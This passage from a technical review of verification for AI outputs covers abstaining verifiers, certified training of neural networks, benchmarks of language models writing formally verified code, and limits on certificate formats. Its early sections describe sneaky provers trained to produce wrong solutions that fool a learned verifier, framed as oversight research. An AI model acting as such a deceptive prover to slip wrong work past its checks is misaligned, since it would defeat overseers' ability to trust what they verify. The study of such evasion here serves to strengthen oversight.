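Amit and colleagues tested their methods on a simple arithmetic task. The methods apply only where someone can write a sound verifier, so they can't replace a learned verifier for ordinary prose. They can still handle parts of a task. For instance, a system could prove its calculations to a fixed verifier, so that a learned verifier would only need to check how the system interpreted the question.

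### Letting a learned verifier abstain

Kirchner and colleagues' verifier gives every solution a score, even when the solution is unlike its training data. An overseer could set two thresholds, accept solutions above the upper one, reject those below the lower one and treat the rest as undecided. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (2026) studies a similar choice, between trusting the score of a verifier that uses little compute and running a stronger check that uses more.

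Thresholds help with ordinary mistakes if the scores are reasonably accurate. They do little against a sneaky prover, because it is trained to produce wrong solutions that score highly, which tends to put them above both thresholds. To resist such a prover, the verifier has to learn to abstain when the evidence could be misleading.

Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers*, built abstention into an image-classification game. The verifier, Arthur, sees only part of each image. A helpful prover, Merlin, chooses parts to lead Arthur to the right class, and a sneaky one, Morgana, chooses parts to lead it to the wrong class. Arthur doesn't know who chose the part, and may answer "Don't know!". That answer counts as a success when the part came from Morgana, because she has not fooled Arthur.

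They explain the benefit of abstention with pictures of boats and islands, all of which contain both sea and sky. Without Morgana, Merlin could show the sea for every boat and the sky for every island, and Arthur could learn this code. Morgana can exploit the code by showing the sky in a picture of a boat. Arthur then does best to abstain whenever it sees only sea or sky, so Merlin, the helpful prover, has to supply better evidence by showing the boat or the island itself.

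Wäldchen and colleagues prove that if Arthur rarely fails with either prover, Merlin's evidence is informative on almost all images. But they measure how often Arthur fails on test images, so in practice the result depends on how good Morgana is. Their experiments used two small datasets, including one of handwritten digits. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) builds on the same framework, including the option to abstain.

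*Trust but Verify* (Sedoc, Zhang and Foster, 2026) tests abstention in language models without any training. One model answers a question and breaks its argument into three to five claims. A second model can accept the argument, reject it or challenge its weakest claim, and the exchange usually runs for up to 12 turns. The system reports an answer only if the second model accepts it and the first never changed it. Otherwise it abstains.

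On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered the questions and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 checked the answers. The system reported 77 percent of its answers, and 84.2 percent of those were right. With GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini, it reported only 43 percent, but 97.6 percent of those were right, compared with about 63 percent of the answers it withheld. If the system had reported every answer with this pair, about 22 percent would have been wrong instead of 2.4 percent.

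The method failed on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set of questions. With weaker pairs of models, accepted answers were sometimes no more reliable than rejected ones, and sometimes less. Sedoc and colleagues attribute this to verifiers that did not know enough about the subject. Such a verifier should abstain more often, but it may not know enough to recognise this. The answering model was not trying to deceive anyone, so even the good results don't show how the system would handle a deceptive prover.

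None of these experiments trained a language model against a learned verifier that could abstain. A trainer could try this by adding an "unknown" verdict to Kirchner and colleagues' game. If the verifier's penalty were 1 for a wrong acceptance and 0.05 for an abstention, Chow's rule would have it accept only solutions to which it assigned at least a 95 percent probability of being correct. The helpful prover would get no reward for an abstention, so it would have to make its solutions clearer. The trainer would have to set the abstention penalty carefully, because a verifier that abstained on everything early in training would give the prover nothing to learn from.

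## What do neural networks lose when trained to be verifiable?

Researchers have trained neural networks to suit an incomplete verifier since at least 2018, in a field called certified training. The networks classify images, and the verifier tries to prove that small changes to an image won't change the network's answer. With this training, the verifier succeeds on nearly every image instead of almost none, but the networks become much less accurate. Normally trained networks label more than 95 percent of images correctly on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. Recent certified networks label about 80 percent correctly when the proof covers very small changes, and about 54 percent when it covers larger ones.

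### What the verifier has to prove

A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three per pixel, each between 0 and 255. The specification for an image requires the network to give the correct label to every version of the image in which no number has changed by more than a limit, ε. Researchers write ε as a fraction of the full range, so 2/255 means each number may rise or fall by up to 2. People can't see such changes, but an attacker can often choose ones that make an ordinary network give the wrong answer.

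Two measures matter here:

- standard accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network labels correctly
- certified accuracy, the share for which a verifier also proves that the label stays correct under every allowed change

The cheapest verifier for this job is interval bound propagation, which runs the network on intervals much as an abstract interpreter runs a program.

### A network with two neurons

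Suppose a network decides whether a single pixel is bright. Its input *x* is the pixel's brightness on a scale from 0 to 1, and it answers "bright" if its score is positive:

```
h1 = max(0, 3x)
h2 = max(0, 2x)
score = h1 - h2 - 0.2
```

Each of the two neurons, *h1* and *h2*, multiplies its input by a weight and replaces a negative result with 0. Networks of such neurons are called ReLU networks.

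If *x* is 0.5 and may change by up to 0.1, the input interval is [0.4, 0.6]. Then *h1* lies in [1.2, 1.8] and *h2* in [0.8, 1.2], so the score lies in [1.2 − 1.2 − 0.2, 1.8 − 0.8 − 0.2], or [−0.2, 0.8]. Some of those scores are negative, so the verifier abstains. But 3*x* − 2*x* is *x*, so the true score is *x* − 0.2, which lies between 0.2 and 0.4. The computed range is too wide because the intervals don't record that both neurons depend on the same pixel.

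Another network computes the same score by adding:

```
h1 = max(0, x/2)
h2 = max(0, x/2)
score = h1 + h2 - 0.2
```

Now each neuron lies in [0.2, 0.3], the score lies in [0.2, 0.4], and the proof succeeds.

In general, when a neuron adds up inputs with weights *w*<sub>*i*</sub>, and the intervals for those inputs have half-widths *r*<sub>*i*</sub>, the interval for the sum has half-width Σ |*w*<sub>*i*</sub>|*r*<sub>*i*</sub>. This explains the difference, because positive and negative weights can cancel in the score, but their absolute values always add up in the interval.

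### How the bounds loosen with depth

The error grows as it passes through more layers. Take two pixels *a* and *b*, both in [0.4, 0.6], and a network in which every layer turns its two values *p* and *q* into *p* + *q* and *p* − *q* + 1. All the values stay positive, so replacing negative ones with 0 has no effect. The first neuron in each layer has these ranges:

| Layer | Value | True range | Interval |
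|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *a* + *b* | [0.8, 1.2] | [0.8, 1.2] |
| 2 | 2*a* + 1 | [1.8, 2.2] | [1.6, 2.4] |
| 3 | 2*a* + 2*b* + 1 | [2.6, 3.4] | [2.2, 3.8] |
| 4 | 4*a* + 3 | [4.6, 5.4] | [3.4, 6.6] |

The first layer is exact. By the fourth, the interval is four times as wide as the true range.

### Putting the bounds into the training loss

Training adjusts a network's weights to reduce a loss. For the bright pixel, a common loss is log(1 + e<sup>−score</sup>), which is small when the score is high. Both versions of the two-neuron network score 0.3 at *x* = 0.5, so both have a loss of 0.55, and ordinary training does not favor either.

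Certified training replaces the score with its lower bound. The subtracting network then has a loss of 0.80 and the adding network 0.60. In the subtracting network, reducing the weight 2 by 0.1 raises the lower bound by 0.06, while increasing the weight 3 by 0.1 raises it by only 0.04. Training therefore reduces the weight on the neuron that cancels part of the other more than it increases the other weight. Over millions of images, such adjustments lead to a network on which the intervals stay tight.

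With more than two classes, the loss is log(1 + Σ e<sup>−*m*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>), where *m*<sub>*i*</sub> is the lower bound on the correct class's score minus the score of class *i*.

Because the bounds are loose, this loss exaggerates the danger and makes the network too cautious. Adversarial training errs the other way. It searches for a change that fools the network and trains on the altered image, so it underestimates the danger whenever the search misses something worse. A method called MTL-IBP combines the two:

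loss = (1 − α) × loss on the attacked image + α × loss from the bounds

*Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) set α to 0.004 for changes of 2/255 and to 0.5 for changes of 8/255 in its CIFAR-10 experiments. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) varied α in a similar method. As α decreased, standard accuracy rose, while certified accuracy rose at first and then fell sharply.

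Surprisingly, training on bounds tighter than interval bounds usually gives worse networks. Melis and colleagues cite research that attributes this to the loss becoming less smooth and so harder to minimise.

After training, researchers switch to a stronger verifier. Melis and colleagues used α,β-CROWN, which splits a hard problem into cases until it finds a proof or runs out of time. It came first in the 2026 competition described in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026). The competition gave 10 points for a correct verdict, 0 for an abstention and −150 for a wrong verdict.

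The stronger verifier can certify many more images. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) lists published results for MTL-IBP on CIFAR-10. At 2/255, a fast verifier certified 51.4 percent of images and a case-splitting one certified 63.2 percent. At 8/255, where training had given the bounds more weight, they certified 34.6 and 35.4 percent.

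### How much accuracy the networks lose

Melis and colleagues compared certified networks with adversarially trained networks of the same seven-layer design. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, such as aeroplanes and frogs, and TinyImageNet has 200. "Survives attack" means that a standard set of attacks found no allowed change that made the network's answer wrong.

| Images | Largest change | Training | Standard accuracy | Survives attack | Certified accuracy |
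|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Adversarial | 88.7% | 72.4% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | Certified | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Adversarial | 73.6% | 42.0% | About 0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | Certified | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Adversarial | 46.8% | 33.2% | About 0% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | Certified | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

The zeros are rough estimates, because they come from only ten images per network, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. De Palma tested 500 images on similar networks and certified 1.2 percent on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, none at 8/255, and 17.4 percent on TinyImageNet at 1/255.

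Certified training therefore improves coverage, as intended. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained network survived attack on 72 percent of images, but the verifier could prove almost none of them safe. After certified training, only 3.3 percent of all images survived attack but could not be proved safe. At 8/255 the figure was 0.9 percent.

Networks trained to be verifiable lose standard accuracy, and the loss depends on the task and on how much the input is allowed to change. On CIFAR-10, standard accuracy was 9.5 points lower with certified training than with adversarial training when each pixel could change by 2/255 of its range, and 19.9 points lower at 8/255. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the certified network lost only 0.6 points even though each pixel could change by 30 percent of its range, and its certified accuracy was 94 percent.

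These comparisons leave out any accuracy lost to adversarial training itself. Baader, Mirman and Vechev (2019), in *Universal Approximation with Certified Networks*, report that the best normally trained networks exceed 95 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. The certified networks are at least 16 points below that figure at 2/255 and at least 41 points below it at 8/255. Some of this gap comes from the seven-layer design. When Melis and colleagues trained such a network on unaltered images alone, to imitate an adversarially trained one, it reached 89.9 percent. For TinyImageNet they compare only with adversarial training, so the full loss may be larger than 6.7 points.

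Other methods give up a little certified accuracy for more standard accuracy. De Palma's best network reached 81.6 percent standard and 64.6 percent certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 43.8 and 27.9 percent on TinyImageNet at 1/255. SortNet, a network designed so that its output can't change by more than its input does, has the highest certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 40.4 percent. At 2/255, its certified accuracy is 56.9 percent, well below the others.

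Progress at 8/255 has been slow. Baader and colleagues reported that the best result in 2019 was 49.5 percent standard accuracy and 32.0 percent certified accuracy. The ReLU network that Melis and colleagues trained in 2026 is about four percentage points better on each.

### Are the comparisons fair?

Kaulen and colleagues argue that researchers have been comparing these methods badly. Every method has settings, such as α, that trade standard accuracy for certified accuracy, but a paper usually reports only one combination. So a method can look worse simply because its developers chose a different balance or spent less time tuning it.

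They ran an automatic search with 300 trials for each method and benchmark. They then kept the settings that no other setting beat on both measures. The table compares some of the results with those from an earlier benchmark study, with standard accuracy first and certified accuracy second:

| Images and largest change | Method | Earlier result | After the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CROWN-IBP (2020) | 67.6% / 57.1% | 76.3% / 60.9% |
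| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SABR (2023) | 77.9% / 63.6% | 80.2% / 64.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Intervals alone | 48.5% / 35.3% | 51.0% / 35.4% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | MTL-IBP (2024) | 36.0% / 27.7% | 39.8% / 30.7% |

Better tuning alone raised CROWN-IBP's standard accuracy by almost nine points. It also raised MTL-IBP's certified accuracy on TinyImageNet above the 28.2 percent that Melis and colleagues report for their newer method. At a perturbation radius of 8/255, the oldest method came within half a point of the certified accuracy of the newest ReLU networks.

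Kaulen and colleagues also found that repeating the same training with different random seeds changed results by up to about 0.5 points. Melis and colleagues' average improvement over earlier ReLU networks on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet is 0.37 points, so it may be noise.

A more serious problem is that researchers commonly choose their settings using the same test images on which they report accuracy, which makes the whole field look better than it is. De Palma did this to keep his results comparable with earlier ones, and Kaulen and colleagues did it in their main experiments. When Kaulen and colleagues chose settings on separate images, the results on CIFAR-10 were almost always worse, though setting aside a fifth of the training images for this purpose may also have contributed to the drop.

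They would like the field to aim for networks that are quick to verify, instead of using ever longer time limits to certify a few more images. Verifying their MTL-IBP networks on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 took 1,311 hours with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 hours and did not change the set of best trade-offs.

### Could a verifiable network be just as accurate?

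In principle, a network can be both accurate and verifiable. Baader and colleagues prove that for any continuous function on a bounded region and any tolerance δ, some ReLU network approximates the function and has interval bounds within δ of the function's true minimum and maximum on every box of inputs.

A trained network is a continuous function. So for any accurate network, there is another that is practically as accurate, and interval analysis can prove almost everything about this second network that a complete verifier could prove about the original.

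Their construction cuts the function into horizontal slices, each at most δ/2 high, and builds every slice from small bumps on a grid. The network caps each slice's output, so the interval error in a slice can't exceed its height. Only the two slices nearest the true minimum and the two nearest the true maximum can add to the error, so each bound stays within δ of the true value however many slices there are.

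Wang, Albarghouthi and colleagues (2020), in *Interval Universal Approximation for Neural Networks*, extend the theorem from ReLU networks to almost every kind in use. They also show that it is little help in practice, because the construction grows exponentially with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, and a grid that divides each number's range into two parts has 2^3072 cells, a 925-digit number. They prove, under a standard assumption in complexity theory, that no efficient method can build such networks in general, even starting from a network that is already robust.

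Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, consider three points on a line at −2, 0 and 2, labeled no, yes and no, with the borders between the labels halfway, at −1 and 1. They prove that no ReLU network of any size allows interval arithmetic to prove the right label at every distance less than 1 from each point.

A network that gives the right labels up to the borders must score exactly 0 at both −1 and 1. Mirman and colleagues show that whenever a network has the same output at two points, the output bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. So at some distance less than 1, the bounds around the middle point include 0, and the proof fails. The network's answers can still be right, for example if its score is 1 − |*x*|.

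The two theorems are compatible because only one fixes the distance in advance. With the function 1 − |*x*|, some network works for each distance below 1 from the middle, but no single network works for all of them. Every point within 0.9 of the middle has a score of at least 0.1, so a network from Baader and colleagues' theorem with δ = 0.05 has a lower bound of at least 0.05 there, and the proof succeeds. At a distance of 0.99, δ must be below 0.01, which takes a more precise network.

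Mirman and colleagues also prove a stronger limit for networks with one hidden layer. Suppose ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 points are spaced two units apart and have alternating labels. No such network lets intervals prove the right label everywhere within a distance α of every point. For α = 0.5, this is impossible with nine points. This doesn't contradict the approximation theorem either, because the theorem's construction uses more layers.

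They offer their results as an explanation of why certified networks lose accuracy. As I read the benchmarks' rules, the three-point theorem explains little of that loss, because the benchmarks require proofs at one fixed distance.

If images with different labels are always more than 2ε apart, a continuous function can label each image correctly throughout its box. Baader and colleagues' theorem then implies that there is a network that can be verified with interval analysis.

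The likelier causes of the lost accuracy are networks that are too small and training that fails to find the right weights, the two explanations Baader and colleagues give for any such failure. Kaulen and colleagues' search improved accuracy without changing the network, so training accounts for some of the loss. In preliminary tests, they also got very good trade-offs from a wider network, which suggests that size matters too. Neither theorem covers how well a network trained on 50,000 images handles new ones. Adversarially trained networks also do much worse at 8/255 than at 2/255, so part of the loss comes from requiring robustness, whether or not anyone can prove it.

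### From classifiers to models that write programs

Similarly, a model that writes programs can produce equivalent versions, some of which are harder to verify. Interval analysis tracks the range of each value separately, so it loses the relationship between 3*x* and 2*x* when a network computes *x* as 3*x* − 2*x*, and between *i* and *j* when a program accesses *a*[*i* − *j*]. Including the verifier in training discourages both forms, which ordinary training does not.

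But the accuracy figures for image classifiers are a poor guide to what such a model would lose. In certified training, the verifier must follow the whole computation that produces the answer, so every layer must suit the intervals. When a language model writes a program, the verifier examines only the program, so the model can use any internal computation to find it, however hard to analyse. The classifier is more like the provers that incurred a legibility tax because they had to solve a problem and justify the answer in the same text.

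A model can write a program with loop invariants, guards or a proof, whereas the verifier of an image classifier has only the weights to work with. If the model fails to write a verifiable program for one task, it can try again, but a classifier has to use the same weights for every image.

Program-writing models are harder to train in one respect. Interval bounds change smoothly with a network's weights, so even a failed proof shows which way to adjust each weight. A program verifier returns a verdict and perhaps a list of failed obligations, which is much less informative.

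What is lost probably depends on the specification for code too. The same kind of network lost twice as much accuracy at 8/255 as at 2/255, so a figure for what a model loses by writing verifiable code means little unless the reader knows what the verifier had to prove. Trainers could also borrow the practice of using a fast verifier during training and a stronger one afterwards. For programs, the verifier could have a short time limit on each training attempt and a much longer one before release.

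## What does verifiable code cost in success rate, length and speed?

A model that has to prove its code correct may fail on tasks it could otherwise solve. It also has more to write, its programs may run more slowly, and some functions have no reasonably short program that a given verifier accepts. For short programs with a precise specification, the best models of late 2026 succeed almost as often with a proof required as without, and a proof costs about a dollar. The effect on speed is much less clear.

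### The same problems with and without proofs

*VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 1,006 competitive-programming problems in Rust, with one attempt at each task. To measure coding alone, the paper gave each model an English description and ran its program on tests. To measure proving alone, it gave the model the specification and a correct program, and the model had to add the annotations that Verus needs. In the full task, the model had only the description and had to write the specification, program and proof.

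| Model | Code alone | Proof alone | Full task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.5% | 13.8% | 6.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 95.4% | 12.5% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 12.9% | 3.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.8% | 13.5% | 3.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 92.1% | 5.5% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 83.9% | 6.4% | 1.5% |
| Qwen 3.6 | 82.5% | 4.6% | 0.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 82.2% | 6.4% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 53.1% | 6.2% | 1.3% |
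| GLM-4.7-Flash | 43.3% | 5.3% | 0.7% |

The four models that were best at coding proved about twice as many programs as the others, but each scored at least 80 points lower on proofs than on code. The gap was widest for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at 87 points, and narrowest for GLM-4.7-Flash, the weakest at coding, at 38. The gap was wider on harder problems. GPT-5.5's code passed the tests at least 95.8 percent of the time at every level of difficulty, but its proof rate on problems from the contest site Codeforces fell from 30 percent for the easiest to 4 percent for the hardest.

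Results on the full task make proving look harder than it is, because models often got the specification wrong. GPT-5.5 wrote a correct specification for only 57 percent of the problems.

Even reading a specification along with the English description made all ten models write fewer correct programs, with losses from 4 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 31 for Qwen 3.6. A common mistake was copying types that exist only in specifications, such as whole numbers of unlimited size, into the program. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models had seen few specifications in training. If so, further training should reduce this loss. For instance, the model that Ma and colleagues trained with a verifier resolved more software issues afterwards.

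### How far newer models have closed the gap

Single-attempt success rates understate how many problems a model can prove with more tries. On a sample of 200 problems, GPT-5.5 proved 20.5 percent in ten independent attempts and 48.5 percent when it could revise its proof ten times using Verus's error messages.

Serbanuta and colleagues later gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest published proofs, all over 500 lines. It proved 18 on the first attempt and 49 within ten. The proofs had been public for months, so some may have been in its training data. But the model also proved every theorem in the Lean version of the benchmark, for which no proofs existed, so there its training data could at most have supplied useful invariants from the Verus proofs.

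Weaker models still have much lower success rates. On the sample of ten Lean theorems, Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 43 of its attempts. Its successor, Haiku 5.5, proved all ten at every effort setting except the lowest, where it proved eight. Serbanuta and colleagues did not repeat the full task, so their results don't show how often newer models can also write the right specification.

Proofs about whole repositories also remain difficult. In *Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification*, Yao, Holzer and colleagues (2026) tested several systems on Vero, a set of 43 such tasks that come with code and specifications. No ordinary coding agent completed more than 3, while the researchers' own system, CoCo-Prover, completed 26.

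### Problems that never reached the benchmark

VeriContest's scores cover only problems that suit the verifier. Xie and colleagues screened 3,654 problems and excluded 2,294, mostly because the solutions needed complex data structures or features that Verus doesn't support, such as floating-point arithmetic.

They then attempted the other 1,360 problems and gave up on 354, or 26 percent, when neither an AI agent nor a human expert could finish the proof within the time limits, which totalled 40 minutes. The most common obstacle was proving that an algorithm finds the best answer, not just a valid one. A producer that had to use Verus under the same limits would have failed on all these problems, although many have ordinary solutions. Better models would solve some of the 354, but most of the excluded problems need a verifier that supports more of Rust.

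Serbanuta and colleagues faced a milder form of this restriction. They had to re-encode the program or specification of 27 problems before their tools could translate it into Lean. In two programs, for example, they replaced hash tables with plain lists. Lookups can take much longer in a list, because the program may have to search all of it, but the team reports no running times. The Lean proofs apply to the re-encoded versions, and the evidence that these match the originals is mostly tests and review.

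### Lines of proof and dollars per function

The median VeriContest problem has 33 lines of code, 26 of specification and 94 of proof, or nearly three lines of proof for each line of code. The average is about four, because a few proofs are very long.

The ratio of proof to code can be higher in larger programs. *Djinnlang* (Henniger, Chong and Amin, 2026) describes a language in which people write only specifications, and a language model writes the program and its proof in Dafny. When the researchers specified Djinnlang's own translator in the language, GPT-6 Astra wrote 4,715 lines of code and 31,823 lines of proof, almost seven times as many. This took 1.4 billion tokens, about 38,000 per line of code or proof, and cost an estimated $1,950.

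Models in such projects use most of their tokens for reading rather than writing. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP\* = RE* (2026) reports that models building a Lean library about a theorem in quantum complexity theory read 30 billion tokens and wrote 86 million, because they had to reread files and error messages at every step. This came to about 238,000 tokens per line, but the library contains mathematics, not verified software.

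Proofs for short programs cost much less. Serbanuta and colleagues spent $1,792 on proofs for 1,007 programs, or about $1.78 each. They then repeated the run, but had a cheap model, GPT-6 Luna, try every theorem first and used Opus 5.5 only when Luna failed. Luna proved 1,146 of the 1,325 theorems, and the recorded cost fell to $643, though some usage records were missing. However, the median proof took 32 minutes instead of about 3.

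CoCo-Prover saves money by dividing up each proof. A router groups the open goals and chooses how to work on them:

- Lean's automation handles routine goals without using a language model.
- A proof writer works on goals that need reasoning.
- A planner proposes lemmas that several goals can share.
- A reviewer looks for false lemmas and for attempts that have become too expensive.

In a test on 30 problems, removing the router raised the cost by 40 percent, and removing the planner raised it by 42 percent. Without the planner, the system also failed to prove three problems that the complete system proved.

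These are the results on three benchmarks of individual functions, with the average cost of a successful proof:

| Benchmark | With GPT-5.6-Terra | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|
| CLEVER | 161 of 161, $0.62 each | 156 of 161, $0.25 each |
| Verina | 189 of 189, $1.30 each | 189 of 189, $0.42 each |
| AlgoVeri | 69 of 77, $1.08 each | 72 of 77, $0.67 each |

CoCo-Prover started with a specification and a finished program, so its cost figures cover only the proofs. On problems that both systems could solve, it cost 1 to 31 percent less than its strongest rival when both used one of the two more expensive models. The savings were larger with DeepSeek's cheap model.

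Better models have lowered the price too. In *ProofCoder* (2026), one simple system proved 31 of 80 lemmas with Claude Sonnet 4.5, at an average of 97 cents, and 48 with the newer GPT-6 Sol, at 18 cents. Training a small model for the job can also lower the price. *Reducing the Costs of Proof Synthesis on Rust Systems* (2026) reports that a Qwen model trained this way succeeded on 49 percent of tasks at $0.61 each. Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on 46 percent at $8.04 each, though only Qwen was allowed to debug its proofs.

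Experts took several months to write a 5,300-line proof about one step of a compiler. In *Machine-Generated, Machine-Checked Proofs for a Verified Compiler (Experience Report)* (Paraskevopoulou, 2026), Claude Code proved a related step correct in about 96 hours, using 7,800 lines. The comparison somewhat favors the model, because it had the experts' proof as a template.

### Does verified code run more slowly?

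The compiler removes proof annotations, so they don't slow the program down. Necula and Lee's packet filters ran about 25 percent faster with proofs than with inserted run-time checks, because the checks take time to execute. Verified code is therefore likely to be slow only if the producer relies on run-time checks or picks a slower algorithm because it is easier to prove correct.

Every reference program in VeriContest has a proof and also meets the contest site's limits on time and memory, so code can be verifiable without being too slow or using too much memory.

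Djinnlang shows how much the producer's choices matter. Its specifications must allow exactly one output for each input, but they set no time limit and leave the choice of algorithm to the model. Henniger and colleagues gave the same three specifications to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, then asked each to make its programs faster.

| Task | Model and version | Lines of code | Lines of proof | Time |
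|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hard Sudoku puzzles | Claude, first | 303 | 929 | 0.65 s |
| | Claude, optimised | 448 | 1,274 | 0.13 s |
| | GPT, first | 76 | 348 | Over 900 s |
| | GPT, optimised | 197 | 468 | 47.8 s |
| Compressing 4 MB of text | Claude, first | 448 | 2,339 | 0.91 s |
| | Claude, optimised | 545 | 2,585 | 0.63 s |
| | GPT, first | 72 | 206 | Crashed |
| | GPT, optimised | 210 | 356 | 25.6 s |
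| Interpreter, a billion steps | Claude, first | 257 | 655 | 76.9 s |
| | Claude, optimised | 1,440 | 2,564 | 18.5 s |
| | GPT, first | 187 | 395 | 211.7 s |
| | GPT, optimised | 359 | 514 | 189.3 s |

Dafny accepted all twelve programs, but on the Sudoku puzzles GPT's optimised program took about 370 times as long as Claude's. GPT's first compression program crashed because it ran out of stack memory, which the proof did not cover.

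Claude's faster programs took 21 hours and cost $1,026, including $666 for optimisation, while GPT's took 33 minutes and cost an estimated $47. Making its interpreter four times as fast took Claude more than five times as much code and almost four times as much proof. Verified code could still be fast, but every optimisation needed its own proof.

Henniger and colleagues did not test unverified programs, so their figures don't show how much the proofs themselves slow the programs down. They also don't know whether GPT would have caught up if it had spent as long as Claude. An overseer who cares about speed should measure it separately or include it in the specification.

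### When a competition required proofs

Developers of SAT solvers faced a similar requirement. A SAT solver decides whether some choice of true and false for the variables in a logical formula makes the formula true. If such a choice exists, it serves as the certificate. Otherwise, the solver has to prove that none exists, and the main track of the annual SAT competition made such proofs mandatory.

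*Certifying Parity Reasoning Efficiently Using Pseudo-Boolean Proofs* (2022) explains that this kept out solvers that depended on any of three techniques, because nobody had an efficient way to write the proofs:

- parity reasoning, which uses whether a number of true variables is odd or even
- cardinality detection, which recognises rules such as "at most two of these five are true"
- symmetry handling, which skips cases that differ only in their labels

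The difficulty lay largely in the proof format. The usual one, DRAT, builds proofs from clauses, which are statements that at least one of several conditions holds. Suppose a formula requires exactly one of *x* and *y* to be true, exactly one of *y* and *z*, and exactly one of *x* and *z*. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the requirements are

*x* + *y* = 1, *y* + *z* = 1 and *x* + *z* = 1.

Adding them gives 2(*x* + *y* + *z*) = 3, which is impossible because the left side is even. DRAT can't express this addition directly. A parity rule on *n* variables takes 2^(*n* − 1) clauses unless the solver introduces extra variables.

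A newer format, VeriPB, uses inequalities instead. In the example, *x* + *y* + *z* must be at least 1.5 and at most 1.5. Since the sum is a whole number, it must be at least 2 and at most 1, which is a contradiction, so the proof is finished.

Symmetry is harder to certify because the solver's shortcut does not follow from the formula. If five people must each have one of four identical rooms to themselves, a solver can put the first person in room 1 without changing whether a solution exists, but the rules don't require that person to be there. The proof format therefore needs a rule for steps that may discard some solutions but never all of them.

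*Certified Symmetry and Dominance Breaking for Combinatorial Optimisation* (2022) describes such proofs in VeriPB. With symmetry breaking, a solver settled 721 test formulas. The checker confirmed 671 of the results and ran out of time or memory on the other 50. Banning symmetry breaking would have left 84 of the 721 formulas unsettled, and the checker confirmed the results for 81 of those. Checking the symmetry-breaking steps took at most 3.2 times as long as finding them for 75 percent of the formulas, and at most 20 times as long for 95 percent.

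*The strength of the dominance rule* (Kołodziejczyk and Thapen, 2024) reports that the SAT competition required DRAT proofs until 2024. The paper proves that VeriPB is at least as strong as another proof system, which is probably stronger than DRAT, although DRAT can already handle a single symmetry. An overseer who fixes a certificate format for AI systems could likewise rule out good methods by accident, and might recover them later with a more expressive format.

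### Functions with no short checkable program

Some languages, called total languages, guarantee that every program stops, for example by allowing only loops whose number of iterations is fixed in advance. The producer then doesn't have to prove that a program stops, but some programs become awkward to write.

*Old Neglected Theorems Are Still Theorems* (2014) gives the example of finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly subtracting the smaller from the larger until one of them is 0. For 42 and 30, this takes five subtractions. In a very simple total language, the program must be given a number of rounds certain to be enough, such as the sum of the two numbers, and would run all 72. A language that also lets a loop end early avoids the wasted rounds.

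Manuel Blum's size theorem, proved in 1967, shows that the loss can be far worse. For any total language, there is a function and a number *k* such that the function has a program of at most *k* characters in a general language, but its shortest program in the total language has more than 2^*k* characters. The same holds for any other computable rate of growth in place of 2^*k*.

One way to prove this is to build the function. Choose a large *k* and list every program in the total language with at most 2^*k* characters. If there are *N* of them, define

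*h*(*i*) = 1 + the output of program *i* on input *i*, for *i* from 1 to *N*, and *h*(*i*) = 0 for larger *i*.

None of the listed programs computes *h*, because program *i* gives a different answer on input *i*. The total language can still express *h* with an enormous table of answers. But a general program can compute *h* by finding program *i*, running it on *i* and adding 1. Its text consists of an interpreter for the total language, which has a fixed length, and the number *k*, which takes only a few digits. If *k* is large enough, the whole program has fewer than *k* characters. The total language can't do this, because no total language can express its own interpreter.

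A producer can instead write in a general language and supply a separate proof that the program stops. Coquand (2026), in *Auto formalisation of Chaitin and of the surprise incompleteness Theorem*, notes that this can shorten the program without limit. But Blum's theorem still applies to the combined length of program and proof, because programs packaged with proofs that a fixed checker accepts also form a total language. So for some functions, a short program exists but every accepted package is enormous. A stronger proof system could handle those functions, but it would have the same problem with others.

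The theorem proves only that bad cases exist, so it has little bearing on everyday code. The function *h* has no use except to differ from every short program in the total language. A programmer can make any program stop by adding a limit of, say, 2^100 steps, which takes a counter and a few lines of code. No computer could run that many steps, so the limit would never change an answer anyone could get.

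The limit guarantees only that the program stops, and proving that its answer is right takes further work. *Tradeoffs in Metaprogramming* shows that restricted languages offer no general way to avoid that work. If a language guarantees some property of its programs' behaviour, then translating a program into it by steps that provably preserve behaviour is at least as hard as proving the property directly. For ordinary functions, the measured figures of a few lines of proof per line of code and about a dollar per function are a better guide than Blum's theorem.

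## What does a verifier's acceptance tell an overseer?

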